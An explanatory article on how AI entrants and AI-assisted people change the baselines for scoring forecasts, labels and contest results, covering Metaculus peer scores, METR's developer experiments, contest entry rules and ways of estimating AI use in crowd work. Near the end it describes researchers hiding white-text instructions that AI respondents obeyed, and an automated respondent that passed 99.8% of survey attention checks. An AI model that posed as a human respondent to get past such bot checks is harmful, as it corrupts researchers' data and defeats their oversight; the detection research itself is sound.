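# Setting baselines for forecasts, labels and preferences when AI systems are part of the crowd

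## Why a score against other participants changes when the participants change

An evaluator judges a forecaster, an annotator or an AI system against a baseline, which very often consists of other participants. A forecasting tournament ranks each entrant against the rest of the field. A company that pays people to label images may count a label as correct when it matches the majority's. Websites that rank chatbots collect visitors' votes between pairs of answers and treat the totals as a record of human taste. When the other participants were all people, a score above the average meant "better than most of the people who took part". AI systems now take part too, some openly as entrants and some through people who hand the task to a chatbot, so the same performance can earn a different score even if the scoring rule has not changed.

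The comparison population is the set of participants whose performance defines what a score means. A relative score, such as a rank or a percentile, depends on how that population did. If a teacher grades on a curve and gives the top tenth of the class an A, 80 points may earn an A this year and a B next year, when stronger classmates enrol. A fixed reference is a standard that doesn't change when participants join or leave. For example, 40 right answers out of 50 are enough to pass a written driving test, whoever else takes it. The weakness of a pass mark is that more people pass when the test is easy.

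### Scoring a probability forecast

The mechanism is easiest to see in forecasting, because the outcome eventually shows who was right. A forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen, and a scoring rule turns that probability and the outcome into a number.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Evaluators average it over many questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is why *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) uses 0.25 as the naive baseline for three language models.

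The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its best value is 0, for certainty in the right answer, and a forecast of 70% that comes true scores −0.36. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains a forecaster 0.009 when the event happens and loses 2.3 when it does not, according to the *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, an online platform where thousands of people forecast public events. Metaculus says it bases its scores on the logarithm because it cares about events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where the log score is more sensitive than the Brier score.

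Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some rules that look sensible are not proper. Suppose the score were the probability given to the outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus calculates that an insincere answer of 5% would average 0.80, while the sincere answer of 17% would average 0.72.

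From the log score Metaculus derives two others. For a yes/no question the baseline score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p).

A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and 70% scores +49 if the event happens and −74 if it does not. The only inputs are the forecast and the outcome, so this is a score against a fixed reference, a coin flip. The peer score of forecaster i is

100 × (ln pᵢ − mean of ln pⱼ over all other forecasters j).

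It is positive when the forecaster's log score beats the average log score of everyone else on the question. (Metaculus normally averages both scores over the time a question stays open. The formulas describe a single moment.)

Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. If xᵢ is forecaster i's log score and S is the sum of all n log scores, the others' average is (S − xᵢ)/(n − 1), and forecaster i's peer score is xᵢ minus that average. Adding up all n peer scores gives S − (nS − S)/(n − 1) = S − S = 0. Any gain for one participant is therefore matched by an equal total loss among the rest, and a score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the average of the others who took part.

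### Ten people, then 27 bots

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, nine others give it 60%, and the event happens. The first forecaster's peer score is 100 × (ln 0.7 − ln 0.6) = +15.4, the best of the ten. If 27 bots had also forecast 80% on the same question, the average log score of the forecaster's 36 rivals would have been −0.30 instead of −0.51, and the forecaster's peer score would have been −6.2.

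| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score among 10 people | Peer score with 27 bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (nine people) | +26 | −1.7 | −22.0 |
| 70% (the forecaster) | +49 | +15.4 | −6.2 |
| 80% (27 bots) | +68 | not present | +7.6 |

The forecaster has gone from first of ten to 28th of 37 without changing anything. The baseline score is +49 and the Brier score is 0.09 in both cases.

This one question illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't measure skill. If the event had not happened, both signs would have reversed. The forecaster would have scored −28.8 among the ten people and +23.2 with the bots included, because the bots would have been more wrong than anyone. The average over many such questions matters more, and the bots' effect on it depends on how accurate they are. If events of this sort happen 80% of the time, the bots are right, and the forecaster's long-run average falls from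 +6.6 to −0.3 when they are added. If the true frequency is 70%, the forecaster is right, and the average barely changes, from +2.2 to +2.7. Adding AI systems therefore changes the baseline for people's scores but doesn't automatically lower them.

### Why evaluators use relative scores anyway

If forecasters are scored against a fixed reference instead, their raw scores depend on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a forecaster who gets 85% of questions right may be brilliant or may have been asked very easy questions. The usual remedy is to match forecasters against each other.

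In Spiro's data, Metaculus's community prediction, a median of its forecasters' predictions weighted towards recent ones, had a Brier score of 0.084 on 568 resolved questions. Spiro then dropped the 154 questions on which all three language models had been extremely confident and correct, since the models had probably seen those answers in training. The community prediction's score worsened to 0.100, even though the crowd's forecasts hadn't changed, because the remaining questions were harder on average.

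In Metaculus's tournaments for bots, the top bot team's baseline score fell from 62 in the third quarter of 2024 to 29 in the fourth. Metaculus attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions, and believed the bots had improved. More uncertain questions do lower baseline scores, because even a perfect forecaster can expect a score of only 0 on a question whose true probability is 50%, compared with 100 on a foregone conclusion. Peer scores largely avoid this problem, because a hard question is hard for everyone who answers it. They also let an evaluator compare people who answered different questions, which matters on a platform where few people answer every question.

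A relative score removes the influence of the questions but adds the influence of the participants, so scores can be compared over time only if the participants stay about as good as they were. Metaculus had a similar problem before bots mattered. Its older "relative score" compared each forecast with the community prediction, so any improvement in the method of aggregation would have made everyone's scores worse. The peer score, as Metaculus notes, no longer depends on that method, but it still depends on who takes part.

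On Metaculus's main site, the community prediction has an average peer score of 12.9, a very good result, but Metaculus cautions that what counts as a good score is different among bots because the competitors differ in skill. For spring 2026, Metaculus computed peer scores in three separate pools (its own bots, all bots, and bots together with its professional forecasters). A GPT-4o bot that Metaculus kept running with only small changes fell from 4th of 55 to 82nd of 96 in under a year. Metaculus attributes the fall mainly to better models entering, though late entrants also shift ranks and the bot's news source changed during that time.

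### Three ways AI entry moves a baseline

AI participants can raise or lower the average, make participants' errors alike, and replace the human judgment the baseline was supposed to measure. These effects often occur together but call for different remedies.

The 27 bots at 80% raised the average, but bots can also lower it. Because the peer score averages logarithms, one terrible forecast can lower it a lot. If a single bot that gave the event a 1% chance joins the original ten people, the forecaster at 70% scores +56.4 instead of +15.4 for the same forecast. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses, draws on bot makers' accounts to report that a recurring fault of bots is to mistake an open question for a settled one and submit a near-certain answer. Such bots can be scored alongside people, since Metaculus (2026) invites bot makers to enter the Metaculus Cup,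 its most popular tournament for people, though without a claim to prizes. An evaluator who knows which accounts are bots can leave them out and recompute the scores.

Similar errors cause problems even when the average doesn't change. A crowd's aggregate tends to be accurate because individual mistakes partly cancel, but Metaculus notes that this works "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way". If n forecasters' errors are equally large on average and each pair correlates at ρ, averaging their forecasts reduces random error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would. For 27 forecasters, that is a little over four independent forecasts at a correlation of 0.2, and one and a half at 0.65. A leaderboard may therefore list 37 participants when three quarters of them are, in effect, one opinion. In the example, the median was 60% among the ten people, but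 with the bots included it is 80% regardless of what the people think.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 found for people in earlier research. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for all three models, so even forecasters with nothing in common would show some correlation. The comparison with people is fair only if the human figure was calculated the same way.

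Evidence from other tasks supports this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. People would probably also agree more often than chance, since they too fall for the most tempting wrong option, and the leaderboard data include no people for comparison. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even across different companies and architectures, so better bots may bring less variety to a crowd.

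For numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough order-of-magnitude questions. Their average errors per question correlated at 0.83, or between 0.6 and 0.7 when the influence of a few extreme items was limited. Errors were not distinguishably more similar within model families than between them, whereas Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer makes errors more similar. None of these studies tests the strongest forecasting bots of late 2026, which search the news and combine several models. The builders of these bots seem to take shared errors seriously. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes two teams that added the model Grok to their mix because its errors differ from those of the other models.

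Replacement is the hardest of the three to notice because the list of participants can stay the same. In the example of ten people, if the nine at 60% each consult the same chatbot and move to 80%, the forecaster at 70% scores −13.4. That score compares the forecaster with nine people whose forecasts no longer reflect only their own judgment. Excluding bot accounts would not fix this, because every account belongs to a person.

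*AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that human forecasters, including professionals, use language models. It cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. It is less clear whether this use has shifted crowd forecasts. Spiro took 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and checked whether the community prediction moved towards what language models would have said. It did, but movement towards the true outcome accounted for the shift, and the remaining movement towards the models' answers was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence that crowd forecasts were unaffected, because by Spiro's own estimate the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, a median hardly reacts to a few copied forecasts,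 and the "after" reading was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for about two months.

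## Deciding whom the score should compare with, and who may enter

The same people may work alone one year and with a chatbot the next, so an evaluator has to choose a comparison group for the score and then write entry rules that produce that group. There are four main options.

| Comparison population | Claim it supports | Claim it cannot support | Cost of maintaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | The system does better than human judgment alone | The system would improve on what people produce now | High: the evaluator must recruit people willing to give up AI, and supervise them |
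| People working as they now do, with AI | The system would improve on current practice | The system exceeds human ability | Moderate, but it recurs whenever people's tools change |
| All entrants, including machines | The system is among the best in this contest | The system does better than people | Low: entrants turn up by themselves |
| People as measured at a stated past date | The system does better than those people did then | The system does better than people do today | Low after the first measurement |

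Suppose an insurer's analysts all consult a chatbot when they forecast political events, and a vendor offers the insurer an automated forecaster. The insurer wants to know whether the automated forecaster beats the analysts as they work now. Beating analysts who weren't allowed to use the chatbot wouldn't show that, and a high rank in a public tournament might only mean that many entrants were weak bots. If the insurer is instead worried about times when the chatbot is badly wrong, it needs to know how well the analysts forecast without it.

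A ranking of all entrants suits someone who wants the best available forecast, whoever made it. Its standard changes as the field changes, as the GPT-4o bot's fall on Metaculus showed. A snapshot of human performance, such as the 2024 results of a group of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records), gives a fixed standard. But those people had the tools available at the time, and the comparison is fair only if the new system faces equally hard tasks.

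### The case for people without AI

Testing people without AI isolates human ability. When someone who consults a model does well, an observer can't tell how much the model contributed. Unaided people are also the right comparison for testing whether humans can check an AI system independently, because a reviewer who consults a similar model may well repeat the first model's mistake.

Fewer and fewer people work without AI, which is a good reason not to use unaided people as the baseline for purchasing decisions. If analysts always have a chatbot open, beating analysts without one doesn't show that a system would beat the analysts an employer actually has. The comparison is still valid for claims about ability, even if few people work unaided. But people who have relied on AI for two or three years may be out of practice, or may have learned from it. An unaided panel in 2026 therefore shows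 what people can do without AI now, which may differ from what people could do before they had it.

"Without AI" also needs a definition. AtCoder (2025), a site that runs programming contests, bans generative AI in its algorithm contests and has had to define what the ban covers. Contestants may not use AI to summarize a problem, find a bug or convert code between programming languages. They may use it to translate the problem statement, but only with a prompt AtCoder prescribes. They may search the web, but should avoid looking at the AI-written overviews that search engines show above the results. They may also use code they wrote with AI before the contest began. If an evaluator only tells participants not to use AI, each participant has to decide alone which of these uses count.

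### What happened when METR asked developers to give up AI

Finding willing participants has become a problem too, at least in software. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments in which experienced open-source developers did some of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers the second one unreliable.

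In both experiments, developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took. Developers earned $150 an hour in the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The second study began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who were paid $50 an hour. By then many developers used agentic tools, which carry out multi-step programming work on their own, and more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. When METR surveyed the developers, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them.

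The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were the ones AI would have helped most.

Withholding tasks can distort the result. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on half of them and does nothing for the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit, and the measured saving is 17%.

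The same kind of selection could affect any panel of people without AI. Those who agree to join are probably the ones who lose least by working without it, so the panel may perform better than unaided people in general would. It is unclear how large this effect would be in forecasting or annotation. Giving up AI for a ten-minute question is a smaller sacrifice than giving it up for a day of programming, and METR's case is harder to interpret because METR believes the pay cut also put developers off. An evaluator can at least count how many people declined and compare how many dropped out of each condition.

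METR has considered several remedies. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. Assigning each person to use AI for every task or for none would also reduce the selection of tasks, but more people would refuse to take part.

A later pilot uses an older model as the baseline, so no participant has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result shows how much better the new model is than the old one, but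 not how either compares with having no AI.

### People with AI

A population of people with AI is easier to recruit but harder to define. For example, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, recruited 991 forecasters through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, and collected their forecasts on 21 November 2023. The participants answered six numerical questions, such as where a US stock index would close on 29 December and how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month.

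Everyone received a chatbot and had to use it at least once. One group's chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's chatbot ran on the same model, with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a much weaker model, DaVinci-003, with instructions not to give forecasts.

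The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth and rescaled the errors to make the six questions comparable. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 with the overconfident one. Other writers cite these reductions of 24% and 28% as gains in accuracy.

The gain is relative to people who used a worse chatbot, because no group worked unaided. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this control so that all participants would engage similarly with the task, and they considered DaVinci-003 roughly as capable as the free chatbots of the time. They acknowledge that their data can't rule out that AI assistants make people perform worse than they would alone, though they think this is unlikely.

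Surprisingly, the deliberately overconfident assistant helped as much as the superforecasting one. Much of this was due to a single question. When asked about the Bitcoin network's computing power, many participants seem to have given something closer to Bitcoin's price, and those with the overconfident assistant entered higher numbers that happened to be nearer the truth. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

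The effect on the crowd also depended on the Bitcoin question. Judged by each group's median answer, the group with the overconfident assistant had the lowest average error across all six questions (0.41, against 0.55 for the control group) but the highest when the Bitcoin question was left out (0.28, against 0.15). Six questions are too few to establish whether a shared assistant makes a crowd less accurate.

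The choice of population could decide whether an AI system beats the baseline. A system with an average error of 0.75 on these six questions would have beaten the control group and lost to both groups with GPT-4 Turbo. The instructions mattered as well as the model, at least when the Bitcoin question is excluded, so "people with AI" is an incomplete description without the tool and how it was set up. The 24% to 28% is now a historical figure, because the participants' version of GPT-4 Turbo couldn't search the internet, while the assistants available to forecasters in late 2026 usually can and are far more capable.

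### Who may enter

Entry rules determine which of these populations an evaluator gets. Under Metaculus's (2025) competition rules, last modified in June 2025, bots can't win tournament prizes unless a particular contest allows it. People may use AI tools "as long as the final submissions reflect their own decisions and understanding". The prize-winners are therefore people with whatever AI help they chose to use.

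Bots that can't win prize money may still forecast, so a rule about prizes doesn't settle who belongs to the comparison population. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) invited people to run a bot account in addition to their own, so one person could account for two entrants.

The condition that a forecast must be the person's own decision is also nearly impossible to enforce, because a forecast that complies can be identical to one that doesn't. Someone who asks a chatbot and enters its answer of 70% appears to comply if they read its argument and found it convincing, but not if they pasted in the number without reading the argument.

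Chess sites have had to deal with machines that are stronger than any person for much longer. Lichess, a free site, gives chess programs their own type of account. Under the rules it published when it introduced them, bots may play rated games against people who accept a challenge, but may not enter tournaments or appear on leaderboards. Lichess's reason is that a contest between bots would come down to who had the most computing power for running Stockfish, a leading chess program. (Bot makers have since set up a Lichess team with bot-only tournaments and a leaderboard of its own. It excludes bots that farm weaker opponents or play too often against other bots from the same owner.)

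A person who plays a bot on Lichess gains or loses only half the usual rating points. Lichess kept some points at stake because people don't try hard when they have nothing to lose, which would make the bot's rating unreliable. It also argued that bots wouldn't visibly change the distribution of ratings as long as they made up less than 0.1% of new accounts. But that threshold is a share of accounts, and a bot can play all day. If one account in 1,000 belongs to a bot that plays 200 games a day while each person plays two, the bot fills 9% of all player slots, counting two per game.

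The harder problem on Lichess is people who secretly consult a chess program. The site looks for them by analysing the quality and timing of their moves and by collecting further data through its own playing software. When it introduced bot accounts, it refused to let ordinary accounts connect through outside software, because doing so would have removed half its defences. Anyone who wants to play openly with a computer's help has to use a bot account.

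The programming contest site AtCoder tried to limit AI use by the amount of automation and had to change the limit. Problems in its heuristic contests have no practical perfect solution, so contestants keep improving a program to raise its score. The earlier rule allowed generative AI in these contests but prohibited automated loops in which the AI repeatedly revises and runs the program. According to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026), some ordinary chat services had begun to run such loops by themselves in response to a normal prompt, so contestants could break the rule without intending to or noticing.

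AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests starting 29 August 2026, except for translation and certain code-completion tools, which suggest the next piece of code as someone types. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that contestants' own reasoning was having less influence on the results, and that those who could pay for better AI had an advantage. AtCoder plans separate Human Only and With AI divisions for its long heuristic contests.

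AtCoder doesn't expect bans to work forever, since it thinks that writing large amounts of code without AI will become increasingly uncommon. It is considering an official AI service, with a fixed allowance for each contestant, that would be the only AI anyone could use. This idea is worth considering outside programming too, because if everyone has the same known assistant, evaluators can describe the population of "people with AI" exactly and reproduce it for as long as the model remains available.

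Enforcement is weak for now. AtCoder bans even code completion in its algorithm contests because it couldn't define which suggestions were acceptable or stop sophisticated ones from appearing unasked, according to its *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC Due to Technological Advancement*. A total ban is easier to state, but someone at home with a second computer can still break it. In *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC and ARC Due to Technological Advancement*, AtCoder relies on contestants' consciences and threatens to block access or take legal action if many people cheat.

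Codeforces, another contest site, had the same problem in 2024. MikeMirzayanov, who announced its restrictions on AI, said the site would treat matching code from two contestants as evidence of cheating if the code wasn't already public. A commenter pointed out that an AI system can write different code each time. Someone replying on behalf of the organizers conceded that they couldn't strictly enforce every rule of an online contest, and compared the problem to that of a contestant secretly working with a large team.

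HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws, divides its entrants by who runs the account. Prins reports in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW, a company's automated system, reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard within months of the site admitting AI entrants. The company has since stopped trying to climb the ranking and considers it settled that AI can compete at that level (XBOW, 2025). CyberScoop found several people in the field who objected to comparing a company's tool with individual bug hunters. HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced that the leaderboard would separate individual researchers from "AI-powered collectives".

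HackerOne's later account rules, the *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026), use a different test. Since 11 May 2026, an account has counted as commercial if it belongs to a company, is used on a company's behalf or receives outside payment for taking part. Owners of commercial accounts must declare that status and verify their identity every year. The accounts must carry a label, and HackerOne can suspend them if their owners hide their status. Ownership is easier to check than AI use, because companies leave legal and financial records. But the test doesn't separate AI work from human work, since it treats a freelancer who runs a dozen AI agents as an individual and a firm whose staff do everything by hand as commercial.

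A person who works openly with AI therefore ends up in a different category depending on the site.

| Site | Person working openly with AI | Automated entrant | Who remains in the ranking of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, ordinary tournaments | Competes as a person | Normally wins no prize | People with any amount of AI help |
| Lichess | Needs a bot account | Needs a bot account | People without a chess program, plus undetected cheats |
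| AtCoder, algorithm contests | Breaks the rules | Breaks the rules | People without generative AI, plus undetected cheats |
| HackerOne | Competes as an individual, unless acting for a company | Carries a commercial label if a company runs it | Individuals with any amount of AI help |

A claim to have beaten "the human leaderboard" therefore means different things on Lichess and on HackerOne. Separate divisions help by giving people who want to use AI a legitimate place to compete, but some may still be tempted to use it secretly in the human division, where a high rank may carry more prestige.

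An evaluator who relies on such a ranking should keep each account's status and results so they can exclude declared bots later. If nobody supervised the remaining people, the evaluator should label them "people, AI use unknown", at least until they have estimated how much AI those people used.

### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, already covers most of what a reader needs to know about a human baseline. Under the standard, a developer that compares a model with people should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. The developer should also describe the conditions of the human test, the resources participants could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. If the human score is neither an average nor the same measure as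 the model's score, the developer should justify the choice. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another reference point, such as expert judgment.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three AI developers with the whole standard, which includes human baselines as one part. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

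The gaps are wider for tests of image understanding. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks, 49 of which report a human baseline. Only one of those benchmarks' papers gives a time limit for participants, and only one gives their screen resolution. The audit's own list of 14 items to record covers recruitment, time limits and screens, but not whether participants could use AI. This mattered little when few people had a capable chatbot, but for a baseline measured in 2026, readers who don't know about AI use can't tell which of the four populations the score refers to.

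A report should therefore state in one sentence who the people were, when the evaluator measured them, and what tools they had. For example, it could say that on 21 November 2023, online volunteers who consulted GPT-4 Turbo made errors 24% to 28% smaller, on six numerical questions, than volunteers who consulted DaVinci-003, a weaker chatbot instructed not to forecast. The shorter claim that "AI assistants make forecasters 24% to 28% more accurate" leaves out all three details.

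## Estimating how much of a crowd's work was done by AI

Evaluators can't see which tools participants use at home, so they have to estimate the AI share, which is the fraction of the crowd's forecasts, labels or answers that AI produced. Most of the evidence on AI use comes from paid online tasks and surveys, where researchers have been trying to measure it since 2023.

The estimate depends on what counts as AI use. Participants may ask a chatbot to fix the grammar of an answer or write all of it, or they may leave the entire survey to an AI agent, a program that reads web pages and fills in forms by itself. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) counted anyone who had AI help with at least one free-text answer, because a researcher can't tell a corrected answer from a generated one. A study that counts only agents could report a much lower figure for the same crowd.

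### Four kinds of evidence

Text classifiers estimate from the wording of an answer whether AI wrote it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, found ready-made classifiers unreliable for their task. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The researchers therefore trained their own classifier to distinguish crowd workers' summaries of medical abstracts from ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts. The workers' summaries came from an experiment that predated ChatGPT, so they were certainly human. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries not used in training.

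Around 1 June 2023, the researchers repeated the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed 46 summaries from 44 workers. The classifier labelled 21 of them (46%) as AI-written. When the researchers required a probability of 98% instead of 50%, it labelled 15 (33%). The often-quoted range of 33% to 46% therefore comes from two settings of one classifier. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher.

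Classifiers do best when AI wrote the whole text. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested six existing detectors on three surveys from before 2020, with several kinds of AI responses added. They measured how often a detector rated a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best detector for each survey scored 0.81 to 0.93 when AI had written every answer from scratch, and 0.64 to 0.74 when it had polished a person's own answers. When an agent imitated a particular respondent through a whole survey, the best scores were 0.55 to 0.68.

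Wang and colleagues did better by examining all of a respondent's answers together. Agents answered more optional questions than people did (ten versus two in one survey), and their answers varied less in length. Combining four such signs raised the average score on agents from 0.61 to 0.75, with only five known human responses for reference. But all these methods need text, which a forecast of 70% or a click on a label doesn't provide.

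A web page can also record typing, pasting and switches to other windows. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed such records for 928 participants in three studies run on Prolific between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged people who had pasted text or typed far too little for the length of their answers, then compared the keystrokes with each flagged answer by hand. About 9% of participants submitted answers consistent with AI assistance or other outside help, despite measures to deter this. Keystroke records can't establish that a chatbot wrote an answer, only that the participant didn't type it.

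Pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use. In Xu and Malkin's surveys, 31% of responses involved at least one copy or paste, so they flagged only participants who had copied a passage from the survey and pasted a passage from elsewhere, or who had pasted at least once for every free-text question. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something. In the main study, 4.7% tried to, but the researchers had since blocked pasting and added bot checks, so the drop doesn't show how much AI use fell.

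Keystroke records also miss anyone who consults a chatbot and types in the answer. This is mainly a problem for forecasts and labels, which take only a moment to type. Retyping a long answer saves no time, so people have little reason to do it.

A third method is to include questions that people and models tend to answer differently. Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text, which people wouldn't notice but software could read. Sixteen participants (1.6%) followed it. Only two of the 16 had low scores on reCAPTCHA, a common automated bot check, so the two methods mostly caught different people. Xu and Malkin asked participants what shape a red ball is. About 80% of suspected AI users called it a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others said "round" or "circle". Such questions miss people who use AI only elsewhere in the survey, and models' answers may change with the next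 release.

The simplest method is to ask workers whether they used AI. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford's business school, nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work. The share of answers written by AI could be much lower, because that figure includes everyone who has ever used it. People may also deny using AI on the task they have just finished. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) identified 31 workers as AI users from especially clear signs, such as implausibly fast work or pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it. Others may say they used AI when they didn't. In Xu and Malkin's ordinary survey, 39% of Mechanical Turk participants said they had used it, and the researchers suspect that some were clicking at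 random.

These measures can give very different estimates for the same people. In one group of workers who faced no restrictions, estimated AI use was 27.6% based on Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier, 15.8% based on the workers' own reports and 10.9% based on clear signs of AI use. An evaluator who reports only one of these figures should at least say which measure it comes from.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

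Any detector flags some human work and misses some AI work. The true-positive rate is the fraction of AI work it flags, and the false-positive rate is the fraction of human work it flags. If s is the AI share, then

flagged share = s × true-positive rate + (1 − s) × false-positive rate.

Solving for s gives

AI share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

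Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI work, wrongly flags 5% of human work, and flags 40% of a crowd's responses. The estimated AI share is (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 41%. If the detector wrongly flags 15% of human work instead, the estimate is (0.40 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 33%. Correcting for missed AI work raises the estimate and correcting for false alarms lowers it, and in the first case the two corrections nearly cancel.

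To measure false positives, researchers can run a detector on answers written before ChatGPT's release. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) asked four OpenAI models whether AI had written the answers to seven surveys. In the four surveys from 2021, where any flag was presumably a false alarm, GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of answers on average and GPT-4 flagged 42%. In the other three, from 2023 and 2024, GPT-3.5 flagged 31%.

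That 31% can't be corrected without the true-positive rate, which Zhang and colleagues didn't measure. If GPT-3.5 detects 90% of AI answers, the AI share is 29%. If it detects only half, the share is 56%.

A false-positive rate from one survey may also be wrong for another. GPT-3.5's rate ranged from 1% to 14% across the four old surveys. In a 2023 survey about energy, GPT-4 flagged 32% of answers, which is less than its average false-positive rate of 42%. The formula then gives a negative AI share, so GPT-4 must have had a lower false-positive rate there than in the old surveys, possibly because the energy answers averaged 14 words, about half as long as the old ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 49% of the same energy answers.

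Rilla and colleagues cite evidence that people's spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared, so a detector might also flag more human writing today than it did in 2021. It is therefore safer to test the detector on the current task than on old answers, using answers from current models and from a verified human panel. The evaluator recruits the people on this panel and supervises them closely enough to know whether they used AI.

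The correction becomes unstable when the detection rate and the false-positive rate are close together. In Wang and colleagues' test, the best existing detectors caught only 12% of the surveys that agents had completed, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The denominator is the difference between the two rates, 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimated AI share by about 14 points. Wang and colleagues' own method caught 28%, which reduces the change to about four points.

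An estimate of the AI share also doesn't identify who used AI. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants did, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 AI users and 45 other people, so a third of the people it flags didn't use AI. A detector that is accurate enough to estimate the share may therefore be far too inaccurate for deciding whom to pay. Researchers do punish people on such evidence. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about crowd work. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-generated responses in their own data, 17 had rejected submissions and 7 had withheld payment.

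### Surveys that AI agents complete alone

Many online studies include attention checks, simple questions meant to catch bots and careless people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks in 6,000 trials. Passing them is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human. But Westwood didn't measure how many automated respondents are taking surveys.

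Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, make this objection. They distinguish a person who gets AI help with answers, a person who hands an agent a survey link, and an agent that operates inside a survey platform with no human involved. In their view, Westwood showed only that the second is possible. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so others can't check the result. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

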